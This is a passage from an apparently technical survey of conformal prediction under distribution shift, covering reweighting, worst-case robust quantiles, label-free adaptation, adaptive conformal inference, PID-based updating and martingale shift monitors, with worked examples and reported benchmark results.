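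*CoFact* applies reweighting to the problem of false claims in a language model's answers. It estimates the density ratio online so the weights can adjust as the prompts keep changing.

### When the relation of outcome to input changes

Weighting the inputs can't correct a conditional shift, because the calibration scores still reflect the old relation between inputs and outcomes. In the earlier simulation, coverage fell to 74% when the noise grew by half at every input. The input distribution didn't change, so the correct density ratio is 1 everywhere and weighting leaves coverage at 74%.

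The weighted method may also give no warning of a conditional shift. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, jet engines with a new type of fault produced sensor readings much like the old ones. The method answered for 63% of the test points and covered 97% of those. For the air-quality sensor in its first winter, it answered for 32% and covered 95% of those. Coverage was good in both cases but not guaranteed, and a large effective sample size, such as the 367 for the jet engines, doesn't rule out such a shift.

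If the inputs and the noise change together, weighting can make coverage worse. Suppose all the inputs in the simulation move near 0, where the noise used to be lowest, and the noise there doubles. The original interval, from −2.51 to 2.51, covers 79% of outcomes. Weighting the calibration points correctly for the new inputs narrows the interval to between −1.64 and 1.64, and coverage drops to 59%. The unweighted interval would have been too wide for the new inputs at the old noise level, and that extra width partly made up for the increase in noise.

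## What can be done when the shift is unknown and no outcomes are available?

Reweighting works only if the user knows that just the inputs, or just the label frequencies, have changed. A user who doesn't know this and has no outcomes from deployment can widen the intervals enough to guarantee coverage under any shift up to a chosen size. Alternatively, the user can use the new inputs to decide how much to widen the intervals, but this usually loses the guarantee.

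### Preparing for the worst shift of a given size

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, give a general recipe for the worst case:

1. Choose a measure of distance between distributions and a radius ρ, the largest shift to allow for.
2. Among all score distributions within that distance of the calibration scores, find the largest possible 1 − α quantile.
3. Use that value as q.

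A shift in the inputs and outcomes can't move the score distribution by more than the size of the shift, so the user only has to consider the scores. For the distances that Cauchois and colleagues study, the worst-case quantile is an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores at a higher level, which depends only on α, the distance and the radius.

With total-variation distance, the level rises from 1 − α to 1 − α + ρ. Since such a shift lowers coverage by at most ρ, it is enough to pick a threshold that only α − ρ of the calibration scores exceed. If the delivery firm wants 90% coverage after any shift of up to 0.05, it has to use its 95% interval, which is 39 minutes wide instead of 22.4. For normal errors and a 90% target, the cost rises like this:

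| Radius | Quantile used | Width, in standard deviations of the error | Calibration points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3.29 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 92% | 3.50 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 3.92 | 19 |
| 0.08 | 98% | 4.65 | 49 |
| 0.09 | 99% | 5.15 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 100% | infinite | no number is enough |

At a radius of 0.1, one delivery in ten could take arbitrarily long, so no finite interval can guarantee the target coverage. A classifier's prediction set would have to contain every label.

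Worst-case intervals can be much wider than the user needs. In the earlier simulation where all inputs moved near 1, the distance was 0.145, which makes the worst-case interval infinite, but widening the original intervals by 31% would have restored 90% coverage.

Cauchois and colleagues mostly use the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between the density ratio and 1. When long-distance orders rise from 10% to 55% of the firm's deliveries, it is 0.1 × 4.5² + 0.9 × 0.5² = 2.25. The new level β solves

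β − √(ρβ(1 − β)) = 1 − α,

which gives 99.6% for this radius and a 90% target. The firm would need at least 243 calibration deliveries for a finite interval. With total variation the same change has a size of 0.45, and no amount of data would be enough.

The chi-squared level stays below 100% for any radius because the divergence is infinite for some shifts, such as when deployment produces errors of a size that was impossible in calibration. The guarantee doesn't apply to those shifts.

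### Small changes to every point and large changes to a few

Total variation ignores how far each point moves. If a sensor that used to report whole numbers starts adding 0.1 to each reading, the old and new readings have no values in common, and the distance is 1. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, therefore use two parameters. Every score may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of the scores may move anywhere. The worst-case threshold is

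q = (the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the calibration scores) + ε.

The worst shift first raises every score by ε, then moves a share ρ of them from just below the threshold to just above it. If each of the firm's errors could grow by 2 minutes, the 90% half-width would rise from 11.2 to 13.2 minutes. If 5% of deliveries could also have errors of any size, the half-width would rise to 19.5 + 2 = 21.5 minutes. Setting ε to zero gives the total-variation rule, so this method also fails once ρ reaches α.

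Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on photographs from ImageNet and handwritten digits from MNIST. They added random noise between −u and u to every pixel and replaced a share p of the labels with wrong ones. They set ρ to p and ε to 2u. In theory, the multiplier on u should be the most that the score can change per unit of change in the image. That value made the prediction sets too large, and they found that 2 was enough.

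Their score is minus the logarithm of a label's probability, so adding ε = 2 divides the probability cutoff for including a label by about 7, for example from 0.15 to 0.02. Coverage reached the 90% target in all the tests, while ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the noise grew. The sets were about as large as with the chi-squared method on ImageNet and much smaller on MNIST. However, the researchers created the shifts themselves, so they knew p and u.

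Aolaritei and colleagues also tested a natural shift, using wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. They tried a grid of values for ε and ρ, and the smallest prediction sets with 90% coverage contained about 7 of the 182 possible labels. But they needed labelled photographs from the new cameras to find those values, so the result doesn't show that a user without labels could choose them. They leave that problem to future work.

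### Where the radius comes from

Cauchois and colleagues suggest looking for parts of the calibration data where coverage is low. They assume that deployment could resemble any large subset of the existing inputs. Their method picks random directions in the input space, such as "older and heavier patients", and finds the band along each direction where coverage is worst. In one experiment, each band had to contain at least a third of the data, and they raised q until the worst band reached the target coverage for 95% of the directions. A faster version uses regression to find the direction in which the scores grow most. The resulting q corresponds to a radius, so it also protects against other shifts of that size, including conditional shifts.

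In the simulation with noise that grows with x, the worst third of the inputs lies above x = 2/3. Covering 90% of outcomes there takes a half-width of 3.02, 20% more than the usual 2.51. If all inputs then moved near 1, the wider interval would cover 87% of outcomes, compared with 79% for the usual one. If they moved near 3, outside the calibration range, the wider interval would cover only 55%.

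Cauchois and colleagues also used new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), which other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedures. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 80% of the new ImageNet images with a 90% target, and 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images with a 95% target. Estimating the radius from weak spots raised coverage on both without making the prediction sets much larger.

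The radius is a poor guide to how much a particular shift will reduce coverage. In a test on nine regression datasets with simulated covariate shifts, Cauchois and colleagues fixed the radius at 0.01. One of the datasets that still reached the 95% coverage target on average had a divergence of 3.65. The worst case assumes that the shift favors exactly the inputs with the largest errors, which is not true of many real shifts.

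A radius set from past data can also be too small. Lee's backtest on pre-pandemic data, for example, greatly understated the later losses. Cauchois and colleagues consider the right level of robustness an open question. Yilmaz and Heckel object that a threshold chosen for the worst case makes the sets needlessly large whenever the actual shift is mild, so they prefer to adjust the threshold to each new batch of inputs.

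### Using the model's confidence on new inputs

If a classifier is less confident on the new inputs, it is probably also wrong more often. Yilmaz and Heckel use this drop in confidence to pick a stricter miscoverage level for the old calibration set. For a 90% target:

1. Find the confidence value that 10% of the new inputs fall below, where confidence is the probability of the model's first choice.
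2. Count the share of calibration inputs below the same value. Call it β.
3. Calibrate on the old labelled data with β in place of α.

Suppose 10% of the new images have confidence below 0.30, compared with 4% of the calibration images. The method then calibrates for 96% coverage. It also makes a similar estimate from the most confident inputs and uses the smaller β.

This method closed much of the coverage gap on several variants of ImageNet, and sometimes nearly all of it. Yilmaz and Heckel also compared it with density-ratio weighting on infographics. Weighting did better when the calibration data included infographics and slightly worse when the data contained only photographs. The two methods gave prediction sets of similar size.

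Yilmaz and Heckel prove that their method reaches the target in a simple model with two labels and two features, where one feature always identifies the label and the other comes to predict it less reliably. They acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage from unlabelled data in general. If a model becomes more confident as it gets worse, β can exceed α, and the method then shrinks the sets. In Lee's three worst tasks, confidence rose while coverage collapsed.

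*Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures confidence by entropy, which is high when a classifier spreads its probability over many labels. The method divides the probability cutoff by u or u², where u is the 90th percentile of entropy on the new inputs. With u = 2, a cutoff of 0.15 falls to 0.075 or 0.0375. If u is below 1, the cutoff stays the same, so the sets never shrink. A refined version also retrains the model on the new inputs to lower its entropy.

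These are their results with u² and a 90% target:

| Test images (coverage / average number of labels) | Ordinary | Entropy scaling | Scaling and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet photographs | 81% / 2.5 | 91% / 7.6 | 91% / 8.7 |
| Artistic renderings | 50% / 3.4 | 72% / 23.3 | 80% / 16.1 |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 3% / 3.4 | 27% / 15.1 | 30% / 10.1 |
| Wildlife cameras | 84% / 3.9 | 88% / 5.5 | 89% / 5.6 |
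| Cells under a microscope | 84% / 82 | 90% / 137 | 93% / 177 |
| Satellite images | 87% / 6.2 | 96% / 15.3 | 94% / 16.4 |

Entropy scaling worked well on the milder shifts, but on the new ImageNet photographs, prediction sets had to include three times as many labels to gain 10 points of coverage. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, coverage stayed far below the target. Retraining helped most on badly distorted images. At the most severe loss of contrast, coverage was 9% with ordinary prediction sets, 60% with scaling alone, and 87% with scaling and retraining together.

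The scaling rule doesn't compare the new entropy with the entropy on the calibration data, so it can enlarge the sets even when almost nothing has changed. On slightly brightened photographs, it raised coverage from 88% to 94%. With two labels, entropy can't exceed 1, so scaling never changes the sets. The rule's effect therefore depends on the number of labels as well as on the shift. Kasa and colleagues offer no coverage guarantee.

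### Calibrating on the model's own guesses

Another approach is to treat the classifier's predictions on the new inputs as if they were the true labels, and calibrate on those. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, analyse when these "pseudo-labels" work. They assume that the label frequencies stay the same and that the inputs typical of each label move by a limited distance. Coverage is then at least

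1 − α − (the classifier's loss on the original data) − L × (the average distance moved).

The loss ranges from 0 to 1 and counts labels that the classifier gets wrong or only barely right. L limits how quickly the classifier's margin, the lead of one label over its closest rival, can change as the input changes. The bound allows coverage below the target even without a shift, because the classifier makes mistakes.

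Pseudo-labels also make the threshold too low. The score here is the negative margin, so the predicted label always has the lowest score. Calibrating on the predicted labels' scores gives sets with at most one label, so their coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy.

Siahkali and colleagues correct for this by replacing the pseudo-label with a random label wherever the classifier's entropy is high. Random labels tend to have high scores, which raises the threshold. They choose the entropy cutoff by checking coverage on labelled data from before the shift. They prove that this method never lowers coverage compared with plain pseudo-labels, but they don't prove that coverage reaches the target.

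They tested the method on images with altered appearance and added noise, with an 80% target:

| Images (coverage / average number of labels) | Ordinary | Plain pseudo-labels | With random labels | Calibrated on true new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, strong noise | 24% / 0.4 | 33% / 0.8 | 53% / 2.3 | 80% / 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, moderate noise | 52% / 0.9 | 49% / 0.8 | 91% / 3.8 | 80% / 2.3 |
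| CIFAR-10, strong noise | 30% / 0.8 | 29% / 0.8 | 78% / 4.8 | 80% / 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100, mild noise | 75% / 4.5 | 42% / 0.8 | 93% / 15.2 | 80% / 5.8 |

Adding random labels made the sets less than half the correct size in the first row and more than twice the correct size in the last. A user without labels couldn't tell which had happened. Entropy scaling did better on MNIST, with 62% coverage under strong noise, but worse on CIFAR-10, with 61% and 39% coverage.

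### What a few labels add

Audited conformal prediction is designed for unknown shift, but it needs some outcomes. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) start with an old classifier and a small labelled sample from the new population. They split the sample in half at random, train an "audit model" on one half to predict whether the old classifier will be right about a given input, and calibrate on the other half.

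With two possible labels, the audit model's output replaces the old classifier's probabilities. If the classifier predicts fraud and the audit model gives that prediction a 60% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 0.6 for fraud and 0.4 for no fraud. Ordinary calibration then guarantees marginal coverage, because the calibration data come from the new population. Calibrating the old classifier on the same data would give the same guarantee. The audit model helps by enlarging the sets where the classifier is likely to fail and shrinking them elsewhere.

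A variant groups inputs by the audit model's output and guarantees coverage within each group, using the regression method of Gibbs and colleagues. The groups that matter are those defined by the classifier's true reliability, which the audit model only estimates. Coverage in such a group can fall below the target by at most

(1 + α) × (share of inputs in the wrong group) / (share of inputs in the true group).

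If the least reliable group makes up 20% of inputs and the audit model misplaces 2% of all inputs, the coverage loss at a 90% target is at most 11 percentage points.

Because it uses new labels, the method needs no assumption about how the data have changed. But the shift has to be over by the time the user collects the sample. If the data keep changing, the new sample will become outdated too, just like the original calibration set.

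### Why unlabelled data can't guarantee useful sets for every class

A prediction set containing every possible label covers every class without any data, so a meaningful impossibility result must account for set size. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove such a result for coverage of each class separately in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. It holds even when the user has unlimited labelled data from before the shift and unlimited unlabelled inputs from after it.

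The proof compares two worlds that look identical to the user. Suppose a clinic's classifier learned that flu comes with a fever, so it gives flu a very low probability for patients without one. After the shift, 20% of patients have a cough but no fever, and another 10% have a fever and flu. The patients without a fever all have colds in one world and a new strain of flu that causes no fever in the other. The patients' records and the old labelled data are the same in both worlds.

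Any method that doesn't use new diagnoses must therefore return the same sets in both worlds. In the world with the new strain, 30% of all patients have flu. A 90% guarantee for flu allows the sets to miss at most a tenth of these cases, or 3% of all patients. To stay within that limit, the sets must include flu for enough patients without a fever to make up at least 17% of all patients. If those patients really have colds, these flu labels are unnecessary and make the average set at least 0.17 labels larger than it needs to be. More unlabelled records can't reduce this excess, because they don't show which world the clinic is in.

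This impossibility result depends on the shift, unlike the earlier one for continuous inputs. There are only a few classes, and enough new labels from each would solve the problem.

Han and colleagues' result applies when the shift can take any form. Assuming covariate shift would rule out one of the two worlds, since the user could estimate from the old data how often patients without a fever have flu. Under label shift, calibrating each class separately on old data still works. But the user has to know that one of these assumptions holds, and can't confirm it from the unlabelled data.

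In Han and colleagues' experiments, the effect of calibrating each class separately on old data varied greatly with the shift. When they calibrated on clip art and tested on photographs of the same 65 kinds of object, separate calibration raised coverage of the worst class from 19% to 86% and the average set size from 1.6 to 3.3 labels. When they moved an action-recognition model to a dataset from another sensor, the worst class had almost no coverage with or without separate calibration. When they calibrated on sketches and tested on photographs, with 345 classes, separate calibration raised coverage of the worst class from 46% to 62%, but it lowered average coverage among the worst tenth of classes from 87% to 78% and nearly tripled the size of the sets.

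A user who has labels from the new population can recalibrate each class. Nine labels per class are enough for finite thresholds at 90% coverage if the guarantee averages over possible samples. Han and colleagues require a stronger guarantee, that all the thresholds from a single sample are valid at once with 95% probability. With 60 classes, this takes at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. With 79 labels per class, their prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-by-class calibration on the same labels, and with 149 they were 2.3 times as large.

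The number of labels needed per class grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, but halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. Rare classes require even more labeling if the user has to label inputs as they arrive. A hospital would have to diagnose about 74,000 patients to find 74 with a condition that affects one in a thousand.

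## Can a deployed system correct its intervals as outcomes arrive?

Many systems learn the true outcome soon after each prediction. The delivery firm, for example, knows within the hour whether its interval contained the actual time. It can widen its intervals after a miss and narrow them after a success, without knowing how the data have changed. Methods that do this can guarantee average coverage over a long period, but not coverage at any particular time. Some reach the right average by returning infinite intervals.

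### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the best-known of these methods. It calibrates as usual but changes the miscoverage level after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the working level at step t, and errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ controls how strongly the method reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005, so the level stays steady on average when one interval in ten misses.

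The long-run guarantee comes from adding up the updates. Over T steps the level moves from α₁ to αₜ₊₁ with t = T, and each miss and success has contributed its share, so

share of misses − α = (starting level − final level) / (γT).

The level can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the interval is infinite and can't miss, so the next update raises the level. Above 1 the interval is empty and always misses, so the next update lowers it. No update is larger than γ, so the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The share of misses therefore differs from α by at most

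(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

For 1,000 deliveries with α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this is 0.95/50, or 1.9 percentage points. The limit on excess misses is tighter because the level can fall by at most 0.15 from its starting point, so at most 10.3% of the intervals can miss. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, that maximum is 12.1%.

The bound doesn't require exchangeability or any other assumption about the data, so it would hold even if an opponent chose every outcome. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) analyses the method with tools from the theory of repeated games. But Barber and Tibshirani (2025) describe the guarantee as weaker than the usual one in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, because it concerns only the average over the whole stream of data.

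### Correct coverage from useless intervals

Suppose the firm's level is 0.1, γ is 0.05, and three deliveries in a row fall outside their intervals. The level falls to 0.055, then 0.010, then −0.035, and the next interval is infinite. Each success then adds 0.005. After seven successes the level is 0, where the rank rule still gives an infinite interval. After eight it is 0.005, where a finite interval needs at least 199 calibration points. With only the original 19 points, the interval would already have been infinite after two misses.

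The level returns from −0.035 to 0.1 after 27 successes. Coverage over the 30 deliveries, including the three misses, is exactly 90%, but eight of the successes came from infinite intervals, which carry no information. Three misses in a row are very unlikely without a shift (about one chance in 18,000 starting from a level of 0.1), so infinite intervals tend to appear when the data have changed and the user most needs information.

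A severe shift can make every finite interval miss. Suppose traffic gets so bad that all new errors exceed the largest calibration error, and the firm keeps its old calibration set of several hundred deliveries. At a level of 0.005, the interval is finite and misses, which lowers the level to −0.040. The next nine intervals are infinite and bring the level back to 0.005. This cycle repeats for as long as the shift lasts. Coverage meets the 90% target, but only because nine in ten intervals are infinite and therefore useless.

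Lee applied adaptive conformal inference to the supply-chain tasks that lost so much coverage during the pandemic. It raised coverage by 47.5 percentage points for shipping conditions, 60.0 for payment terms and 71.8 for sales group. For sales group, however, the average prediction set grew to between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible labels, or about 340 to 409 labels. Averages that high could come from a cycle like the one above, with most sets containing every label, or from sets that were all very large, and in either case the sets would not help someone choose a sales group.

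Lee judges that only the shipping-conditions model was still usable after updating. Its prediction sets contained about 13 to 14 of the 45 labels, or 30%. Tasks that had kept most of their coverage gained little from updating.

On one of these tasks, changing the score worked better than updating. Lee tried adaptive prediction sets with a penalty for low-ranked labels, calibrated once on the old data. The coverage loss for sales group fell from 73.5 to 10.4 points, with sets averaging 232 labels. For shipping conditions, the penalty slightly increased the loss.

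### Choosing the step size

A large step size lets the level follow a shift quickly but also makes it react more to random variation. If a shift causes half of the intervals to miss, the level initially falls by an average of 0.02 per step with γ = 0.05, and by 0.002 with γ = 0.005.

Gibbs and Candès analysed this trade-off in a simplified model of a changing environment. Their bound on the coverage error is smallest when the step size γ equals √(2δ), where δ is the average change per step in the level that would give exactly the target coverage. A step size of 0.005 suits a δ of about 0.00001, and a step size of 0.05 suits a δ a hundred times as large. Users rarely know δ, so the formula mainly supports using larger steps in less stable settings.

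In their tests on real data, Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 and a coverage target of 90%. In one test, they predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks, using a model refitted every day to the previous 1,250 trading days. They plotted coverage over 500-day windows for four stocks on which a fixed level had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage varied no more than it would if each interval independently had a 10% chance of missing the outcome. The adaptive level also performed well on the other eight stocks.

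In the other test, Gibbs and Candès predicted Joe Biden's vote in the 2020 US presidential election for about 3,000 counties, which they ordered by time zone to imitate how results came in. Coverage dropped sharply whenever the time zone changed if the level was fixed, but stayed near 90% when the level adapted.

A method that updates the level still needs a good score. In the stock test, the score was each error divided by the predicted volatility. Without this division, typical errors rose and fell with the market's volatility, and coverage swung much further from the target even though the method still updated the level.

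### Updating the threshold directly

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, update the threshold q instead of the miscoverage level. Their three-part method borrows from PID controllers, which engineers use to hold a quantity such as temperature at a set value.

The first, quantile tracking, raises q by 0.9η after a miss and lowers it by 0.1η after a success, for a 90% target. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set η to a tenth of the largest recent score. If the delivery firm's largest recent error is 19.5 minutes, a miss adds about 1.8 minutes to the half-width and a success removes about 0.2. Three misses in a row increase the half-width from 11.2 to 16.5 minutes, whereas adaptive conformal inference would have returned an infinite interval.

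Quantile tracking has a similar long-run guarantee if the scores have an upper limit b. With a fixed η, the share of misses after T steps differs from the target by at most (b + η)/(ηT). If b is ten times η, the difference is at most 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps.

The second part, error integration, adds a correction based on the total excess of misses so far. The correction is small at first and grows steeply as the excess builds up. This extends the guarantee to scores without an upper limit, but only because the correction can become infinite, so the method can still produce an infinite interval if the excess grows large enough.

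The third part, called scorecasting, uses another model to predict the next score, so the interval can widen before outcomes start to fall outside it. This helps when the errors follow a pattern, such as a daily cycle in electricity demand. When they don't, the extra model only adds noise, and Angelopoulos and colleagues found cases where it made coverage and width less stable.

On forecasts of Amazon's share price, coverage drifted around 90% for both quantile tracking and adaptive conformal inference when step sizes were small, and it generally drifted further for adaptive conformal inference. With large step sizes, both methods kept coverage very close to 90%, but adaptive conformal inference did so by frequently returning infinite intervals.

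### Combining several settings

Later methods run several versions with different step sizes and give more weight to those that have done well recently. AgACI, which Margaux Zaffran and colleagues proposed in 2022, combines the resulting intervals. DtACI, from Gibbs and Candès's *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adjusts the weights on the step sizes over time.

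*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with 343 PID controllers. Its method, PID-Expert, favors controllers whose recent intervals have been narrow with few misses, and it penalizes misses more heavily when the combined interval has been missing too often.

They tested it on simulated outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 around a changing mean, while the model always predicted zero. Every method below had overall coverage between 89.7% and 90.6%, averaged over 100 trials:

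| Method (mean width / lowest coverage over 500 steps) | Constant mean | Gradual change | Sudden jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DtACI | 3.30 / 87.8% | 5.80 / 87.0% | 4.53 / 86.1% |
| AgACI | 3.30 / 87.5% | 5.69 / 87.0% | 4.44 / 84.8% |
| Conformal PID | 3.41 / 89.2% | 5.08 / 88.8% | 4.26 / 88.8% |
| PID-Expert | 3.34 / 88.6% | 4.98 / 87.3% | 4.17 / 87.3% |

When nothing changed, DtACI and AgACI came closest to the ideal width of 3.29. After sudden jumps, the PID methods gave narrower intervals and their coverage dipped less. In that test, the mean started near zero, alternated between −1.5 and 1.5, then returned to near zero. Someone who knew when the jumps would happen could have kept 90% coverage throughout with an average width of 4.12. PID-Expert's intervals were 1% wider than that, and DtACI's were 10% wider.

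PID-Expert's intervals were 2% narrower than a single PID controller's in all three tests, but its coverage dipped slightly lower. It also lacks the unconditional guarantee. Liu and colleagues' proof that the long-run share of misses is at most α assumes that a large enough penalty makes misses rarer than the target.

Several of these methods also have guarantees over short periods, but these limit regret, not coverage. Regret is how much more loss a method has than the best single setting over the same steps. For PID-Expert, the loss is the interval's width, scaled so that a typical starting width counts as 1, plus a penalty if the interval misses the outcome. With the settings from one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the bound allows an average excess loss of about 0.8 per step over 100 steps, if losses are as large as they assumed when choosing those settings. A method could satisfy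 this bound and still have poor coverage for 100 steps.

*Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) bases each correction on how far the outcome was from the edge of the interval, whereas the earlier methods use only whether the outcome fell outside it. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) bounds the largest interval its algorithm returns. If the data are exchangeable, the algorithm's expected average coverage falls short of the target by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√T, where T is the number of predictions, which is close to the best possible.

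### Betting against exchangeability

Updating the intervals can hide a serious change by keeping overall coverage near 90% while the intervals grow. A separate monitor can warn the user that the model needs attention. Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, do this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the data are no longer exchangeable.

Each new outcome gets a p-value, which is the share of scores at least as large as its own, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A run of small p-values means the model's errors have grown.

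The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. A simple bet on small p-values multiplies this wealth by 1.5 − p after each outcome, so a p-value of 0.05 raises it by 45% and a p-value of 0.95 lowers it by 45%. The bet is fair when all p-values are equally likely, because the multiplier then averages 1. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a threshold c.

If the data stay exchangeable, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most 1/c, where c is the wealth that triggers it, because nobody can expect to profit from fair bets. If a gambler who starts with 1 and stops at 100 had more than a 1% chance of getting there, their expected final wealth would be more than 1. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the risk of a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitoring continues.

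If normal errors suddenly double in size, this bet multiplies the wealth by about 1.16 per outcome on a typical path, so the wealth grows from 1 to 100 in around 30 outcomes. In practice, detection takes longer because the gambler doesn't know when the change will come or in which direction. Betting on small p-values before anything has changed loses about 4% of the wealth per outcome on a typical path, which leaves almost nothing to bet when the shift arrives. Practical versions therefore spread the wealth over several bets and hold some of it back.

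Another option is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which adds up the winnings of a series of gamblers, one starting at each past step. It detects late changes sooner but has the weaker guarantee that the average time until a false alarm is at least c steps.

### Shifts a system can and can't adapt to

An ordinary martingale can raise an alarm about a harmless change. If the inputs move to a region where the model makes smaller errors, large p-values become more common, which can also make the martingale grow.

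*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor designed to adapt before it raises an alarm. It runs two martingales side by side. One tracks only how far new inputs are from earlier ones. When it detects a change, the system starts weighting the calibration scores by estimated density ratios, as in weighted conformal prediction. The main martingale then computes its p-values from the weighted scores, so it tests whether the weights fully account for the change.

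The two results together suggest a diagnosis:

- If only the input martingale reacts, the system has adapted to a covariate shift and doesn't need an alarm.
- If both react, the covariate shift is too extreme for weighting to correct.
- If only the main martingale reacts, the relation of outcome to input has probably changed.

The diagnosis can be wrong. If the inputs and the relation change together, both martingales react, and the result looks like an extreme covariate shift. The main martingale may also react because the estimated weights are inaccurate, since its limit on false alarms assumes correct weights. A 2026 correction to the paper added the further condition that a shift can depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues note that this condition holds in the setting they tested.

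On medical spending data with a harmless covariate shift, the ordinary martingale raised alarms even though coverage stayed at or above the 90% target. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage on target and raised no alarms. When photographs were brightened by increasing amounts, WATCH raised no alarm for the mild changes but did for the most severe one.

Prinster and colleagues also measured how many outcomes each method needed to detect a harmful change in the relation of outcome to input, with the risk of a false alarm limited to 1%. The alternative in the last column monitors the rate of misses directly:

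| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Monitoring misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Scores are more informative than a record of hits and misses because errors can grow noticeably before they exceed q. This probably explains part of the difference, although the alternative also needs extra data held back for testing. Under the weaker guarantee, which limits only the average rate of false alarms, WATCH was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. Weighting reduced needless alarms but didn't speed up detection.

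These monitors use the model's errors, which is an advantage over the input-based detectors that failed to predict the coverage losses in Lee's study. But the monitors still need more than 100 outcomes to detect a change. Adaptive conformal inference responds to the first miss, so a system can use it to adjust the intervals while the monitor collects enough outcomes.

### What retraining adds

Wider intervals compensate for a model's errors without reducing them. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the intervals had to be 5.56 wide when the mean was 1.5 away from the prediction. If the model had learned the new mean, intervals 3.29 wide would have been enough. Gibbs and Candès recommend refitting the model on the latest data at every step to keep the intervals short.

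The evidence from the pandemic is less encouraging. Lee retrained the models for the three worst tasks every quarter. Coverage rose by 18.9 percentage points for shipping conditions, 15.5 for payment terms and 2.2 for sales group, which had started at 0.0%. None of these gains was statistically significant after correcting for the three comparisons. Each result also came from a single random seed, on tasks where coverage varied greatly between seeds.

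Most of the improvement came in the last two months of the test period. Until a model has enough examples from after the change, retraining mostly repeats what it learned from the old data. For severe shifts in this study, updating restored coverage but produced very large sets, while retraining left most of the coverage loss in place.

### Late outcomes

All of these guarantees assume that each outcome arrives before the next prediction. Gibbs and Candès left open the problem of outcomes that arrive late or in batches.

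Delayed outcomes can make adaptive conformal inference overcorrect. In the earlier example, three misses led to eight infinite intervals. Suppose instead that every outcome arrives 20 steps late and all finite intervals miss after the shift. If the level is still 0.1 when the first outcome from after the shift arrives, 21 intervals have already missed, and two more will miss before the level turns negative. The remaining misses then arrive and push the level down to −0.935. The firm returns 208 infinite intervals in a row, continuing long after the updates had widened the intervals enough.

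The argument still gives a long-run bound, but a looser one, because the level can go further outside its normal range. With a delay of d steps, the step size γ in the bound's numerator becomes (d + 1)γ. For a delay of 20 and 1,000 observed outcomes, this raises the possible deviation from 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points. A smaller step size reduces the overreaction but slows the response to new shifts.

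Predicting the errors can help when feedback is slow. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal PID control on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with an 80% coverage target. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020 to 2021, the official ensemble's intervals contained the true number only twice, while the intervals from conformal PID control contained it seven times. The scorecasting model had learned from errors in other states, which were going through the same wave, so it didn't have to rely on California's late outcomes alone.

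Systems that forecast several steps ahead receive feedback for the short forecasts first. *Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) adjusts the intervals for all forecast lengths together. This noticeably widened some intervals and narrowed others.

### Missing and selectively observed outcomes

If outcomes go missing at random, the system can skip those updates, and the only effect is that it adapts more slowly. Correction is harder when decisions determine which outcomes the system sees. For example, a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans.

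The long-run guarantee then applies only to approved applicants. Suppose the lender approves 60% of applicants and its intervals cover 90% of their outcomes. If the intervals would have covered only half of the rejected applicants' outcomes, coverage across all applicants is 74%. The lender would still measure 90% from its records, and it could not detect the gap from the updates or from a monitor that relies on outcomes.

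The lender could approve a random tenth of the applications it would normally refuse and count each of those outcomes ten times. The updates would then be right on average for all applicants. But with γ = 0.05, a single miss in this group would lower the level by 0.45, enough to make the intervals infinite. The lender would need a much smaller step size, which would make the system adapt more slowly.

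*Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) studies systems whose past data influence which action they take next, and so which outcomes they record. It uses a separate threshold for each action and proves that its algorithms achieve the best possible worst-case error rate, up to a constant factor.
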